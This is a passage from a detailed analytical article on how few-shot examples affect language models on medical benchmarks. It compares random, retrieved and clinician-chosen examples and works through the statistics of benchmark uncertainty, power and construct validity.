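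The question-answering results don't fit a neat division between exam questions and labelling tasks. GPT-4 gained 5 points on MedQA, about as much as on its best extraction tasks, and 13 on PubMedQA, more than on any of them. Chen and colleagues' PubMedQA score rose from 62.8% with no examples to 75.8% with five, while Nori and colleagues' GPT-4 scored 75.2% on the same dataset with no examples and about a point less with five. Chen and colleagues' examples seem to have raised GPT-4 to a score that a different prompt could reach without them. The two groups may have used different versions of GPT-4, but a large few-shot gain can be a sign of a poor zero-shot prompt.

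On PubMedQA, GPT-3.5 scored 65.6% without examples, 46.0% with one and 69.2% with five. LLaMA 2's score also fell and then rose, from 55.2% to 26.6% to 60.0%. A single example can show only one of the three possible answers (yes, no and maybe), and both models may have favoured the answer in the example. With five examples, Chen and colleagues found a gain of 3.6 points for GPT-3.5 on this dataset, whereas Nori and colleagues had found a loss of 11.4, so even the direction of the effect depended on the prompt.

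Five examples changed GPT-4's ROUGE scores by less than 2 points on each of the four summarization and simplification datasets. Imitating the reference style should raise ROUGE scores, so the examples evidently did little to make GPT-4's output match it.

### One example and six medical models

Models can also respond to examples in opposite ways on the same task, as the six open medical models in *MedGPT-oss* did when matching patients to clinical trials. Each of the 4,936 queries combines a patient's notes with a trial's entry criteria, and the model chooses from "eligible", "partially eligible", "not eligible" and "not enough information".

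| Model | Zero-shot | One example | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu | 52.07% | 48.91% | −3.16 |
| Hulu-Med | 51.01% | 47.00% | −4.01 |
| MedGPT-oss | 48.81% | 55.60% | +6.79 |
| QoQ-Med | 45.20% | 47.41% | +2.21 |
| OctoMed | 40.96% | 40.02% | −0.94 |
| MedGemma | 31.03% | 52.24% | +21.21 |

Of the six models, Lingshu performs best without examples and MedGemma performs worst. With one solved example, MedGPT-oss ranks first and MedGemma second. A hospital choosing a model by zero-shot scores would therefore reject MedGemma, even though it outperforms four of the other five models when given an example.

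The MedGPT-oss paper attributes its model's gain to a superior ability to use the example, and the losses of other models to distraction. That may be right, but an example could also help for simpler reasons. The scoring counts any reply that matches none of the four options as wrong, so MedGemma may have gained partly by answering in the right form. The answer key also comes from relevance grades that correspond to only three of the options, so "Not enough information" is never correct. An example with one of the other answers might make a model choose that option less often, which could raise its score without improving its grasp of the trial criteria.

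The same models gained practically nothing on X-ray summaries. Scores there are based on matching medical terms rather than exact wording, so learning the expected style from examples raises them little. The X-ray in the example also comes from another patient, so it provides no information about the findings in the query.

MedGemma's results show especially clearly that the benefit of examples depends on the task. The model gained 21 points on trial matching and 11 on BRIDGE, gained nothing on X-ray summaries, and lost 2 points on LiveClin. The tests may have used different versions of MedGemma, but it would still be misleading to call the model simply good or bad at learning from examples.

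### Sorting tasks by what they leave to learn

Considering what a competent doctor from another hospital would need to be shown can help predict whether examples will be useful for a medical task. The doctor could usually answer an exam question without any examples, but would need the local rules for a labelling task and a completed form for a structured record. An unfamiliar type of image might require several contrasting cases. Many real tasks combine these needs. Clinical coding, for example, requires a set layout and local rules, but also knowledge of the codes, which a few examples can't supply.

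| What the task leaves to learn | Typical task | What examples can add | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam knowledge | Choosing a diagnosis from listed options | Rarely the missing fact; sometimes a clearer idea of how to answer | Usually small gains or none; 5 points for GPT-4 on MedQA in the tests by Chen and colleagues |
| Local labels | Deciding what counts as a symptom, or who is "partially eligible" | The labelling rule, if there are enough examples to cover the labels | Substantial gains on extraction, according to Wu and colleagues; gains and losses on trial matching in *MedGPT-oss* |
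| Output structure | Filling in fields for drug, dose and status | The layout and the expected level of detail | Large gains for weak models; little left to gain for strong models that follow written instructions |
| New visual distinctions | Telling two similar findings apart on a scan | Contrasting pictures, if the model can see the difference | Gains for some models on SMMILE's open-ended questions, but losses for most once the prompt listed the answers |

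## Random, retrieved and expert-chosen examples compared directly

The first two views disagree about whether better-chosen examples would raise scores. A fair test changes only the selection rule and keeps the model, queries, instructions and number of examples the same. Most studies that come close to this compare random examples with retrieved ones rather than expert-chosen ones, because paying clinicians to pick examples for thousands of queries would cost far more than using a program.

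### How retrieval works

Retrieval usually relies on an embedding model, which turns a text or image into a list of numbers so that items with similar content get similar lists. The program first embeds every item in the pool. When a query arrives, it embeds the query in the same way and compares it with each item, typically by

similarity = (q · x) / (|q| × |x|)

Here q and x are the query's and the item's lists of numbers, treated as vectors. The dot product q · x is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |q| and |x| are the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The program ranks the pool by this value and inserts the k highest-ranked items, with their answers, before the query.

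For the referral letter about the woman with jaw pain, such a program would probably skip the man with six years of dull headaches and pick letters about older patients with new headaches or failing sight. With medical images, a program that compares only pictures may find a similar X-ray with an unrelated question, while one that compares only questions may find the same question about a different organ.

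### Medprompt

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, used retrieval as one part of Medprompt, the first method to take GPT-4 past 90% on MedQA. GPT-4 first wrote step-by-step reasoning for the training questions, and the researchers discarded every question it got wrong. For each query, Medprompt then retrieved the five nearest remaining questions, with their reasoning, as examples. GPT-4 answered the query five times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt selected the most common answer.

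The researchers added these techniques one at a time on MedQA. Random examples raised the score by 2.2 points, worked reasoning by 3.4, and voting over shuffled options by 2.2. Only the switch to retrieved examples tests selection, and its effect has to be estimated. With five fixed examples, GPT-4's own reasoning and no voting, the score was 86.9%. The full method reached 90.2%. If voting accounts for 2.2 of the 3.3 extra points, about 1.1 are left for retrieval, or some 14 of the 1,273 questions. This estimate is rough because the effect of each technique depends on the order in which the researchers added them.

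The later tests on o1-preview make a cleaner comparison because the prompts differed only in how the program chose the five examples. Prompts with retrieved examples scored an average of 0.2 points higher than those with random ones across the six exam sets. On exam questions, the choice of examples seems to change the score by about a point at most.

Medprompt also compares reasoning written by clinicians for Google's Med-PaLM 2 prompts with reasoning written by GPT-4. With the clinicians' reasoning in its five examples, GPT-4 scored 83.8% on MedQA, 3.1 points less than with its own. One example asks which muscle could help correct a marathon runner's rib pain. The clinicians explain, in essentially one sentence, only that the pectoralis minor originates from the relevant ribs. GPT-4's explanation also names the muscle mainly responsible for the movement, notes that it isn't among the options,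 and describes how the pectoralis minor could act instead.

This result shows that an expert's explanation isn't automatically the most helpful one for a model. Expert-written examples could still be useful, since the clinicians wrote these for a different model and for a whole dataset rather than for one query.

### Labelling text

Selection matters more when a model has to label text. *Improving few-shot named entity recognition for large language models* (Ge, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4, LLaMA 3 70B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on five datasets drawn from hospital notes, research abstracts and Reddit posts about opioids. The models had to mark terms such as diseases, chemicals or the effects of drug use. The researchers averaged the results for randomly chosen examples over four draws, so that one lucky or unlucky set could not decide the result.

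The comparison covers four retrieval methods. TF-IDF counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. SBERT, ColBERT and DPR use neural networks to compare meaning. The table shows how many F1 points each method gained over random examples, averaged over datasets and models.

| Examples in the prompt | TF-IDF | SBERT | ColBERT | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +8.8 | +8.4 | +7.3 | +6.8 |
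| 10 | +6.3 | +6.9 | +3.5 | +6.1 |
| 20 | +6.2 | +5.6 | +2.1 | +4.3 |

In BRIDGE, choosing five examples by similarity rather than at random added about as much as five random examples had added over zero-shot. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew, probably because a larger random set is more likely to contain a relevant example. *Low-resource classification of mobility functioning information in clinical sentences* (2023) reports the same trend with much older models. Its retrieved examples beat random ones in 23 of 28 comparisons, but the average advantage fell from 0.08 with one example to 0.02 with eight.

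*Retrieval augmented generation based dynamic prompting for few-shot biomedical named entity recognition* (Ge, Das and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, covered only GPT-4 and LLaMA 3. Adding GPT-OSS raised the average advantage of TF-IDF with ten examples from 3.5 to 6.3 points. If the other two models' scores stayed the same, GPT-OSS must have gained about 12 points from the better selection. It had gained only 1.8 points from random examples in BRIDGE. The tasks differ, but a model that seems not to need examples may not have been given useful ones, in line with the first view.

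Xi, Deng and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition*, gave GPT-4o written definitions and warnings about common mistakes before adding any examples. Retrieved examples still raised its F1 score from 70.2 to 77.6 for rare diseases and from 31.4 to 51.8 for other diseases. Random examples improved the score for other diseases only marginally. The scores with retrieved examples are slightly inflated because the researchers tried nine numbers of examples and reported the best result.

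For symptoms, no selection rule beat the zero-shot score of 23.0. The whole collection has only 396 marked symptoms in 1,041 documents, so many examples would have contained none. GPT-4o's main error was marking complaints such as fatigue and nausea that the annotators had left out, and it evidently could not infer from a few retrieved examples why they had done so.

The broadest comparison covers more kinds of task. Feng, Ronzano and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language model performance*, tested five models with three random or three similar examples. These are some of GPT-4's scores with the longer of their two instructions:

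| Task (dataset) | Zero-shot | Random | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions (DDI) | 35.0 | 29.1 | 40.9 |
| Chemical–protein relations (ChemProt) | 38.3 | 37.6 | 47.4 |
| Gene–disease links (GAD) | 51.5 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Disease names (NCBI Disease) | 59.0 | 66.0 | 70.6 |
| Disease names (BC5-disease) | 55.5 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| Topics in cancer research (HoC) | 54.5 | 56.2 | 60.9 |
| Questions about abstracts (PubMedQA) | 70.6 | 74.2 | 75.4 |

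Over all 12 datasets with few-shot results, random examples raised GPT-4's score by 2.1 points on average and similar ones by 5.6. The choice mattered most on datasets about relations between drugs, chemicals and proteins, where random examples lowered the score. It made very little difference on PubMedQA.

BC5-disease is an exception, with similar examples scoring 7 points below random ones. One possible reason is that the sets also differed in how many examples contained a name. For tasks that involve marking names, Feng and colleagues chose two similar examples with a name and one without, while the random sets could have any mix.

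### Eye scans and X-rays

The evidence on images is more mixed. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on detecting glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from eye scans and clinical notes. It compared eight random examples, the eight most similar to the test case, and eight from different clusters of similar cases. It also tested its own rule, FADS, which balances the examples by diagnosis and by a patient characteristic such as gender. Each gap in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among patient groups.

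| Selection | Accuracy | Gender gap | Race gap | Ethnicity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 64.9% | 5.1 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| Random | 65.0% | 4.1 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| Similar | 65.3% | 3.2 | 4.2 | 15.0 |
| Clusters | 64.7% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 12.7 |
| FADS | 66.4% | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |

Choosing examples at random, by similarity or by cluster gave almost the same accuracy, and none of these methods did noticeably better than using no examples. But the gap between ethnic groups was much larger with similar examples than with random ones, so an average score can miss a change that matters to patients.

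Li and colleagues attribute the gaps to examples that come mostly from one group, and they found that more lopsided sets tended to have larger gaps. But the random and similar examples were almost equally lopsided by ethnicity, so this can't explain why their gaps differed, though chance might. The make-up of the random examples implies that the smallest ethnic group accounts for less than 7% of the pool. If the same is true of the 1,000 test patients, changing fewer than five answers in that group could move the gap from 8.5 to 15 points.

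Two of the paper's tables also conflict on the results for eight examples. The second table's row for similar examples matches the first table's row for random ones, and its row for FADS matches the first table's row for similar ones, so at least one table seems to be mislabeled. The study is a good reason to report results by patient group, but weak evidence that retrieval itself is unfair.

*MedICL* (2026) found a much larger effect of selection, using open-ended questions from VQA-RAD. Its system chooses examples, checks whether the model can reproduce their answers, and then combines answers from several sets. The paper has no plain random baseline, but it compares versions of the system that differ only in how they choose examples. The system scored 31.20 with random examples, 39.75 with nearest neighbours, and 43.60 with its own selection rule. Under that rule, it searches for examples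 that show the same type of scan and the same or a neighbouring body part, and that together cover different aspects of the question.

With checking and voting in place, nearest neighbours scored 8.6 points higher than random examples. Without those steps, nearest neighbours scored 33.75. The best zero-shot score was 29.80, though the researchers took it from a 2023 paper instead of measuring it again. The model, LLaVA-Med 7B, also dates from 2023.

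### Neighbours that give away the answer

A model can score higher with retrieved examples without learning more from them, because the examples most similar to a query from the same dataset often share its answer as well as its wording. The letters most like the one about the woman with jaw pain would mostly have the answer "urgent", so a model could get her case right by repeating the most common answer among the examples. The models tested by Long and colleagues tended to do this.

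Suppose a model repeats an example's answer on a share c of queries and ignores the examples on the rest. If that answer is right with probability m for retrieved examples and r for random ones, then

advantage of retrieval = c × (m − r)

With invented values of 40% for c, 70% for m and 50% for r, retrieval gains 8 points without the model learning anything about medicine. Some systems also put the most similar example last, the position where a matching answer influenced the model most in SMMILE.

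Image datasets are especially prone to this problem. VQA-RAD has 3,515 questions about 315 images, or about 11 per image. Unless the split keeps all questions about an image on the same side, the nearest example may be another question about the same scan.

The tests with altered pools in *MedICL* suggest that shared wording and answers matter. When the examples for VQA-RAD came from SLAKE and PathVQA instead, the score for plain retrieval fell from 33.75 to 29.40, slightly below zero-shot, even though SLAKE also consists of radiology images.

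Corrupting 10% of the labels in the pool lowered plain retrieval's score by a further 5.7 points, to 28.10. If the model had copied one example's answer each time, it should have lost only about a tenth of its score, or 3.4 points. Wrong examples may therefore have harmed its answers in other ways too, although the paper gives only one figure per condition and some of the drop could be due to chance. The full system lost only 1.2 points, apparently because its checking step removed most of the bad examples.

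In text labelling, a retrieved example can already contain the term the model has to label. If a retrieved post has "codeine addict" marked as an effect of drug use, the model only has to mark the same words in the new post. That would explain why TF-IDF, which compares words without regard to meaning, did so well in the tests by Ge and colleagues. But they also found that a pool of 100 labelled examples gave LLaMA 3 most of the benefit of the full training set. Close matches are rarer in a small pool, so repeated terms are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

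Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated the two possibilities better in *From Introspection to Best Practices*, though they used ordinary photographs. They asked yes-or-no questions and swapped "yes" and "no" in all eight examples. With random examples, or examples with similar pictures, the swap had no effect on six open models. With similarly worded questions, the models followed the swapped answers, and their accuracy fell well below 50%.

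The researchers take this as a sign that the models can learn a new rule, but it seems more likely that the models repeated the answer to a nearly identical question. All eight examples showed the rule in every condition, so a model that had worked it out shouldn't have needed examples worded like the question. GPT-4o kept giving truthful answers throughout, so stronger models may be less prone to this kind of copying, or less willing to give false answers.

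Xu and colleagues found that IDEFICS 80B, an open model from 2023, did better on medical images with examples whose questions were worded like the test question than with random examples. Removing or replacing the images in random examples made little difference on PathVQA and SLAKE, so any gain from examples on those two datasets came mainly from the text.

Retrieval can still be useful to a hospital, because similar patients often have the same diagnosis. A system that finds an old case and repeats its answer may often be right. But its score will depend on how closely the next patient resembles someone in the archive, and it may do badly on the unusual cases where a doctor most wants help.

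### Clinicians' choices against chance

Very few studies compare clinicians' examples with random ones on the same queries. In the 2023 GPT-4 tests, the clinicians' exam questions did no better than random ones. The clearest later comparison is *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), which involved 200 patients at a fertility clinic.

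DeepSeek-R1 received the patient's details and the diagnosis and treatment plan that doctors had already chosen, and had to write the reasoning that connects them. It did this with no examples, with five random ones, and with six that physicians had selected to cover the main treatments. Specialists with more than ten years' experience then rated the reasoning from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced it. Because the prompt already contained the plan, examples could not help the model by revealing it.

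The table shows the ratings for clinical accuracy. IVF is fertilization in a laboratory dish, ICSI is the injection of a single sperm into an egg, and PGT is genetic testing of embryos.

| Treatment | Patients | No examples | Random | Physicians' selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | 140 | 3.88 | 3.90 | 4.20 |
| ICSI | 38 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 4.11 |
| PGT | 22 | 3.64 | 3.86 | 4.18 |
| All | 200 | 3.85 | 3.91 | 4.18 |

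Random examples hardly changed the accuracy rating, while the physicians' examples raised it by a third of a point. For instance, one couple needed genetic testing of their embryos because both partners carried the same harmful mutation. Such embryos have to be created by ICSI to avoid contamination with other DNA. With no examples or random ones, the model wrongly reasoned that ordinary IVF would be enough because the man's semen was normal.

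This result supports the first view less clearly than it seems to, because the physicians' examples differed from the random ones in three ways. There were six instead of five, they covered more treatments, and their reasoning was much fuller. Liu and colleagues credit both the coverage and the depth of reasoning, but judging by their figures, depth seems to have mattered more. The random set contained only IVF cases, so better coverage should have helped most with ICSI and PGT. Yet the physicians' examples beat the random ones by 0.30 points for IVF, compared with 0.14 for ICSI and 0.32 for PGT. The same five random cases with equally thorough reasoning might have done nearly as well.

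The marking method mattered here too. GPT-4o also rated the reasoning by the same criteria, and its average scores for all three prompts were between 3.96 and 4.00. Researchers relying on these scores alone would have concluded that the examples made no difference.

Both studies used one set of expert-chosen examples for many different patients or questions. No published test appears to compare examples written for a single medical query, such as those in SMMILE, with the same number of random ones.

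## How large a difference these benchmarks can detect

The missing test, which would replace the clinicians' examples on SMMILE's 111 queries with random ones, might be inconclusive. With so few queries, chance variation in the answers could hide a real difference. Published tests that found no difference between two ways of choosing examples may have missed one for the same reason.

### The error in one score

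A benchmark's queries are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how large that difference typically is. For n independent queries, each marked right or wrong, and a score of p (written as a fraction),

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model gets 40% of 111 queries right, the standard error of its accuracy is about 4.65 points. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors to each side, runs from about 31% to 49%.

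Rieff and colleagues give error figures for SMMILE. They resampled the 111 results 1,000 times and reported the standard error of each score, which was between 3 and 5 points for the 15 models' open-ended scores. GPT-4o's few-shot score appears as 49.88 ± 4.69. The 4.69 is one standard error, so the 95% interval is wider, running from about 41% to 59%.

The formula assumes that queries are independent. In VQA-RAD, many questions share an image, so a model that misreads one scan may get several questions wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for such data, which grows when answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together. The correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but by only about 10% on another reading test.

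### Comparing two prompts on the same queries

When two prompts face the same queries, most answers usually stay the same, and those queries reveal nothing about which prompt is better. Let b be the number of answers that change from wrong to right when the examples change, and c the number that change from right to wrong. Then

difference = (b − c) / n

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

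In a hypothetical test on SMMILE's 111 queries, new examples correct 25 wrong answers and make 15 right answers wrong. The score rises by 9.0 points with a standard error of 5.6, so the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 20. The new examples could be slightly harmful or very helpful. If they had corrected 12 answers and made 2 wrong, the gain would still be 9.0 points, but the interval would run from about 3 to 15.

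A results table with only the two scores doesn't show this distinction. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, one change to a system raised the score by 3.0 points and another raised it by 3.5. The smaller gain was better evidence of improvement because far fewer answers had changed.

When only a few answers change, an exact test is safer than these formulas. It calculates how often a fair coin, tossed once for each changed answer, would give a result at least as lopsided. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that such a test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to reach the usual 5% threshold. On SMMILE, six answers equal 5.4 points. A smaller gain can't reach the threshold even if the examples make no correct answer wrong, and the scores of five of the 15 models changed by less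 than that in the open-ended version.

The SMMILE paper doesn't report b and c, but its scores put limits on them. According to the model judge, GPT-4o answered about 36 queries correctly without demonstrations and 55 with them. At most 91 answers can have changed, and even if all 91 did, the 95% interval for the gain would just exclude zero. By the clinicians' marks, GPT-4o went from 37 correct answers to 48. That gain is distinguishable from chance only if no more than 31 answers changed, and the paper doesn't report how many did. GPT-4o's gain by the judge's marks was the largest of the 15, and the largest of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

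### How many queries a small effect needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. If d is the share of answers that change and δ is the true difference, both written as fractions, the number of queries needed is roughly

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. A benchmark needs about 1,950 queries to detect a difference of 2 points when 10% of the answers change. It needs about 7,840 to detect a difference of 1 point, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of queries required.

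Sample-size software can give the wrong number of queries for a paired comparison. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five formulas and tools. Three return a figure meant for two separate groups of queries, and a common shortcut for adapting that figure to paired data gives about half the correct number. In one example, with scores of 65% and 60%, the shortcut gave 515 queries instead of 1,028.

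The same formula, solved for δ, gives the smallest difference that a benchmark of a given size can detect with 80% power.

| Dataset | Queries | If 10% of answers change | If 30% of answers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMMILE | 111 | 8.1 points | 14.1 points |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 3.9 points | 6.8 points |
| MedQA (US) | 1,273 | 2.5 points | 4.3 points |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 1.4 points | 2.4 points |

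SMMILE's average gain from the clinicians' demonstrations was 6.7 points, less than either figure in its row. So if random examples gave one model a gain of 1 point and the clinicians' examples gave it 6.7, a test on SMMILE would probably miss the difference. Averaging over 15 models would help, since the models' individual random errors partly cancel out. It wouldn't remove the chance error from which queries were chosen, because all 15 models answer the same 111.

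Much larger benchmarks can also be too small to distinguish models with close scores. Kotawala compared adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a general exam benchmark with 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs, the benchmark had too few questions to detect, with 80% power, a gap of the size observed. That rose to six pairs when the calculation allowed for questions on the same subject being related.

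### The GPT-4 comparison again

Nori and colleagues found a "negligible" difference between clinicians' examples and random ones on GPT-4, but they reported no error bars or counts of changed answers. The appendix lists the sizes given above for MedQA and MedMCQA but none for PubMedQA. The published PubMedQA scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with 500 questions. The intervals below are based on two guesses about how many answers changed.

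| Dataset | Clinicians' minus random | 95% interval if 10% changed | 95% interval if 20% changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, five options | −0.4 | −2.1 to 1.3 | −2.8 to 2.1 |
| MedQA, four options | +0.9 | −0.8 to 2.7 | −1.5 to 3.4 |
| MedMCQA | −1.0 | −1.96 to −0.05 | −2.4 to 0.4 |
| PubMedQA | −0.4 | −3.2 to 2.4 | −4.3 to 3.5 |

These tests could have detected a large effect. A 5-point benefit from the clinicians' selection would be hard to reconcile with the results on any of the four datasets. A 2-point benefit, about as much as random examples added over using none, is still possible on PubMedQA and the four-option version of MedQA.

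The two MedQA rows use the same 1,273 questions, with one wrong option removed in the second version, so they are not separate evidence. The clinicians' examples gave 5 fewer correct answers than random examples in the first version and 12 more in the second, a reversal that looks like chance.

The MedMCQA result is borderline. Random examples gave 42 more correct answers than the clinicians' set, a gap that chance would rarely produce if fewer than about 11% of the answers changed. One such result among four comparisons is not very surprising, but it does make a worthwhile benefit from the clinicians' set unlikely on that dataset.

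The results support Nori and colleagues' cautious conclusion that expert selection may not be necessary for strong exam scores, but they don't show that selection has no effect. To show that two prompts are practically equivalent, researchers would have to choose a margin before the test, say 2 points either way, and then find that the whole interval lies inside it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance, though for a different kind of test. If 10% of the answers changed, the MedMCQA comparison would barely meet a 2-point margin, and the other three comparisons would not meet it.

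### One draw is not enough

All these intervals describe the luck of the queries. The examples bring luck of their own, because one random set may happen to suit a model better than another. If researchers test R fixed sets of examples on the same n queries and average the results, the uncertainty is roughly

(standard error)² = Q / n + D / R

where Q is the variance between queries and D the variance between sets. More queries shrink only the first term. A benchmark with a million questions and one fixed set of examples would measure the quality of that set very precisely, without showing how well the selection rule usually works.

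In the GPT-4 comparison, each question had its own random draw of examples, so good and bad draws largely cancelled out. The clinicians' set was fixed, and the intervals above don't include the uncertainty from using that particular set. Another panel of clinicians might have picked examples that scored a point or two higher or lower. SMMILE has less of this problem because each query comes with its own demonstrations, although only 11 people wrote them.

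Zou, Guo and Xi (2026), in *Decoupling Parcellation from Classification*, measured how much scores on a medical task vary with the random draw of solved cases used as examples. They used software to measure the volumes of 36 brain regions on MRI scans, then gave a language model the volumes as text, along with the person's age and sex, and asked whether the person had Alzheimer's disease. They repeated selected tests five times, with a new draw each time. Every prompt with examples had equal numbers of patients and healthy people, so the proportion of each answer was the same in every draw.

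Across random sets of examples, the F1 score had an average standard deviation of 1.8 points on a 100-point scale for DeepSeek-v3, a very large model, and 5.0 points for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The largest standard deviation was 10.8 points, for Qwen with six examples. The difference between two sets has a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of a single set, so two random sets would typically differ by about 2.5 points for DeepSeek and 7 for Qwen. A study that tried one expert-selected set and one random set on Qwen could therefore report a 7-point advantage for expert selection even if the experts had chosen no better than chance.

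The examples caused only part of that variation. DeepSeek's scores also varied by 1.4 points between runs with no examples, because the model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. If the two sources of variation are independent, different examples account for a little over 1 point of DeepSeek's spread.

For DeepSeek, the small number of patients matters more than the draw. The test set had only 81 people, 21 of them with the disease, and half of the study's 95% intervals for F1 were at least 23 points wide. Zou and colleagues also combined the five runs as if they had tested 405 people, which made the intervals about 50% narrower. But the same 81 people appear in every run, so an unusual patient counts five times. Repeating the runs gives a better estimate of how a model does on these patients, but no information about how it would do on others. Miller warns against pooling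 repeated answers this way.

Results outside medicine show how misleading a single set of examples can be. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) compared hand-picked and random examples for GPT-3.5 on five reasoning datasets. With hand-picked examples, the model scored 73.5% on school mathematics problems, against 67.8% with random ones, but on a test of everyday reasoning it scored 73.1% against 81.0%. Hand-picked examples gave higher scores on two datasets and lower scores on three. The paper reports only one score per method on each dataset, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from skill in choosing examples and how much from the particular sets.

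The remedy is to compare an expert set with many random ones. If the experts chose no better than chance, their set is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the probability that it comes first among R random sets is

1 / (R + 1)

If an expert-chosen set is compared with five random sets and is no better than they are, it will still score highest about one time in six. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 random sets. Even then, the result would apply only to that one expert set. Testing expert selection as a method would require sets from several panels.

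### Reordering the same problems

SMMILE++ has 1,038 problems, compared with 111 in SMMILE, but it doesn't solve the shortage of queries because it adds no new patients, images or questions. Rieff and colleagues made it by leaving out the problems they classed as reasoning problems and reordering the demonstrations in the rest. A problem with two demonstrations gives two versions, one with three gives six, and one with four or more gives 24, the maximum.

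The published error bars treat the versions as independent. GPT-4o's zero-shot score on SMMILE++ is 38.41 ± 1.51, and 1.51 is the error that the formula for one score gives for 1,038 separate queries. But a zero-shot prompt contains no demonstrations, so all 24 versions of a problem are the same prompt.

If the model gives the same answer each time, the number of independent queries that would give the same precision is

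effective number = (Σ m)² / Σ m²

where m is the number of versions of each original problem. The paper doesn't state how many originals went into SMMILE++, but any combination that adds up to 1,038 gives an effective number between about 43 and 70. The standard error of GPT-4o's score is then about 6 to 7 points, four or five times the published figure. It is also larger than the 4.6 points on the original SMMILE, so for zero-shot scores the bigger benchmark is probably the less precise one.

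When the prompt includes demonstrations, reordering them produces different prompts, and averaging scores over several orders reduces the random variation due to order. The published error bars are still too narrow, because reordering can't reduce the random variation due to which problems the clinicians wrote.

The reordering also changes how much each problem counts toward the average. A problem with four demonstrations now counts 12 times as much as one with two, so zero-shot scores moved a good deal even though the order of the demonstrations can't affect them.

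| Model | Zero-shot, SMMILE | Zero-shot, SMMILE++ | Few-shot gain, SMMILE | Few-shot gain, SMMILE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.56 | 38.41 | +17.32 | +8.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 29.90 | 34.79 | +12.69 | +19.01 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 25.27 | 28.92 | +16.52 | +6.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.62 | 17.53 | +5.96 | +14.01 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 11.42 | 16.39 | +12.24 | +1.18 |

Rieff and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL-72B overtook GPT-4o on SMMILE++ and that demonstrations had broader benefits there. Both changes could come from the new weights and the missing reasoning problems, even if no model used its demonstrations better. The answer cue was also less useful on SMMILE++, where always choosing the most common answer among the demonstrations scored 17.70, compared with 26.30 on SMMILE.

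The paper reports an average open-ended gain of 9.4 points on SMMILE++. Like the published average for SMMILE, this figure matches the table only if LLaVA-Med is excluded. Including it lowers the average to 7.3 points. Neither figure independently confirms the gain on SMMILE, because all the problems in SMMILE++ come from SMMILE.

The reordered versions are still useful for measuring how much a model's answers depend on order. For an overall score, researchers could average the scores for each problem's versions and then average across problems, so that each problem counts equally. To estimate the error in the overall score, they should resample whole problems, with all their versions, instead of single versions.

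## How to build a few-shot clinical test that separates the explanations

Even with enough queries and draws, a benchmark can precisely measure the wrong ability. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should check a medical benchmark against hospital data before using it to rank models. Psychologists similarly compare scores on a depression questionnaire with psychiatrists' diagnoses.

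Alaa and colleagues tried this on MedQA. For each question, they took the correct drug or diagnosis and searched the records of a large academic medical center for 10 doctors' notes that had it in the plan. Then they tested whether models that answered the exam question correctly also got the answer right for those patients.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, if right on MedQA | Real cases, if wrong on MedQA |
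|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

The last column is not in the paper. It follows from the other three if every question has the same number of matched cases:

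accuracy after a wrong answer = (r − α × m) / (1 − m)

where m is the MedQA accuracy, r the accuracy on real cases, and α the accuracy on real cases whose MedQA question the model got right.

Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct MedQA answer is a weak predictor of success with similar patients, because α is not much higher than r. That comparison understates the link because, when a model answers most MedQA questions correctly, most of r comes from those same questions and the two figures can't differ much. PMY MedLlama made the right decision in 45% of cases after a correct MedQA answer and in about 9% after a wrong one. The difference is smallest for GPT-4, which often gave no answer to the real notes.

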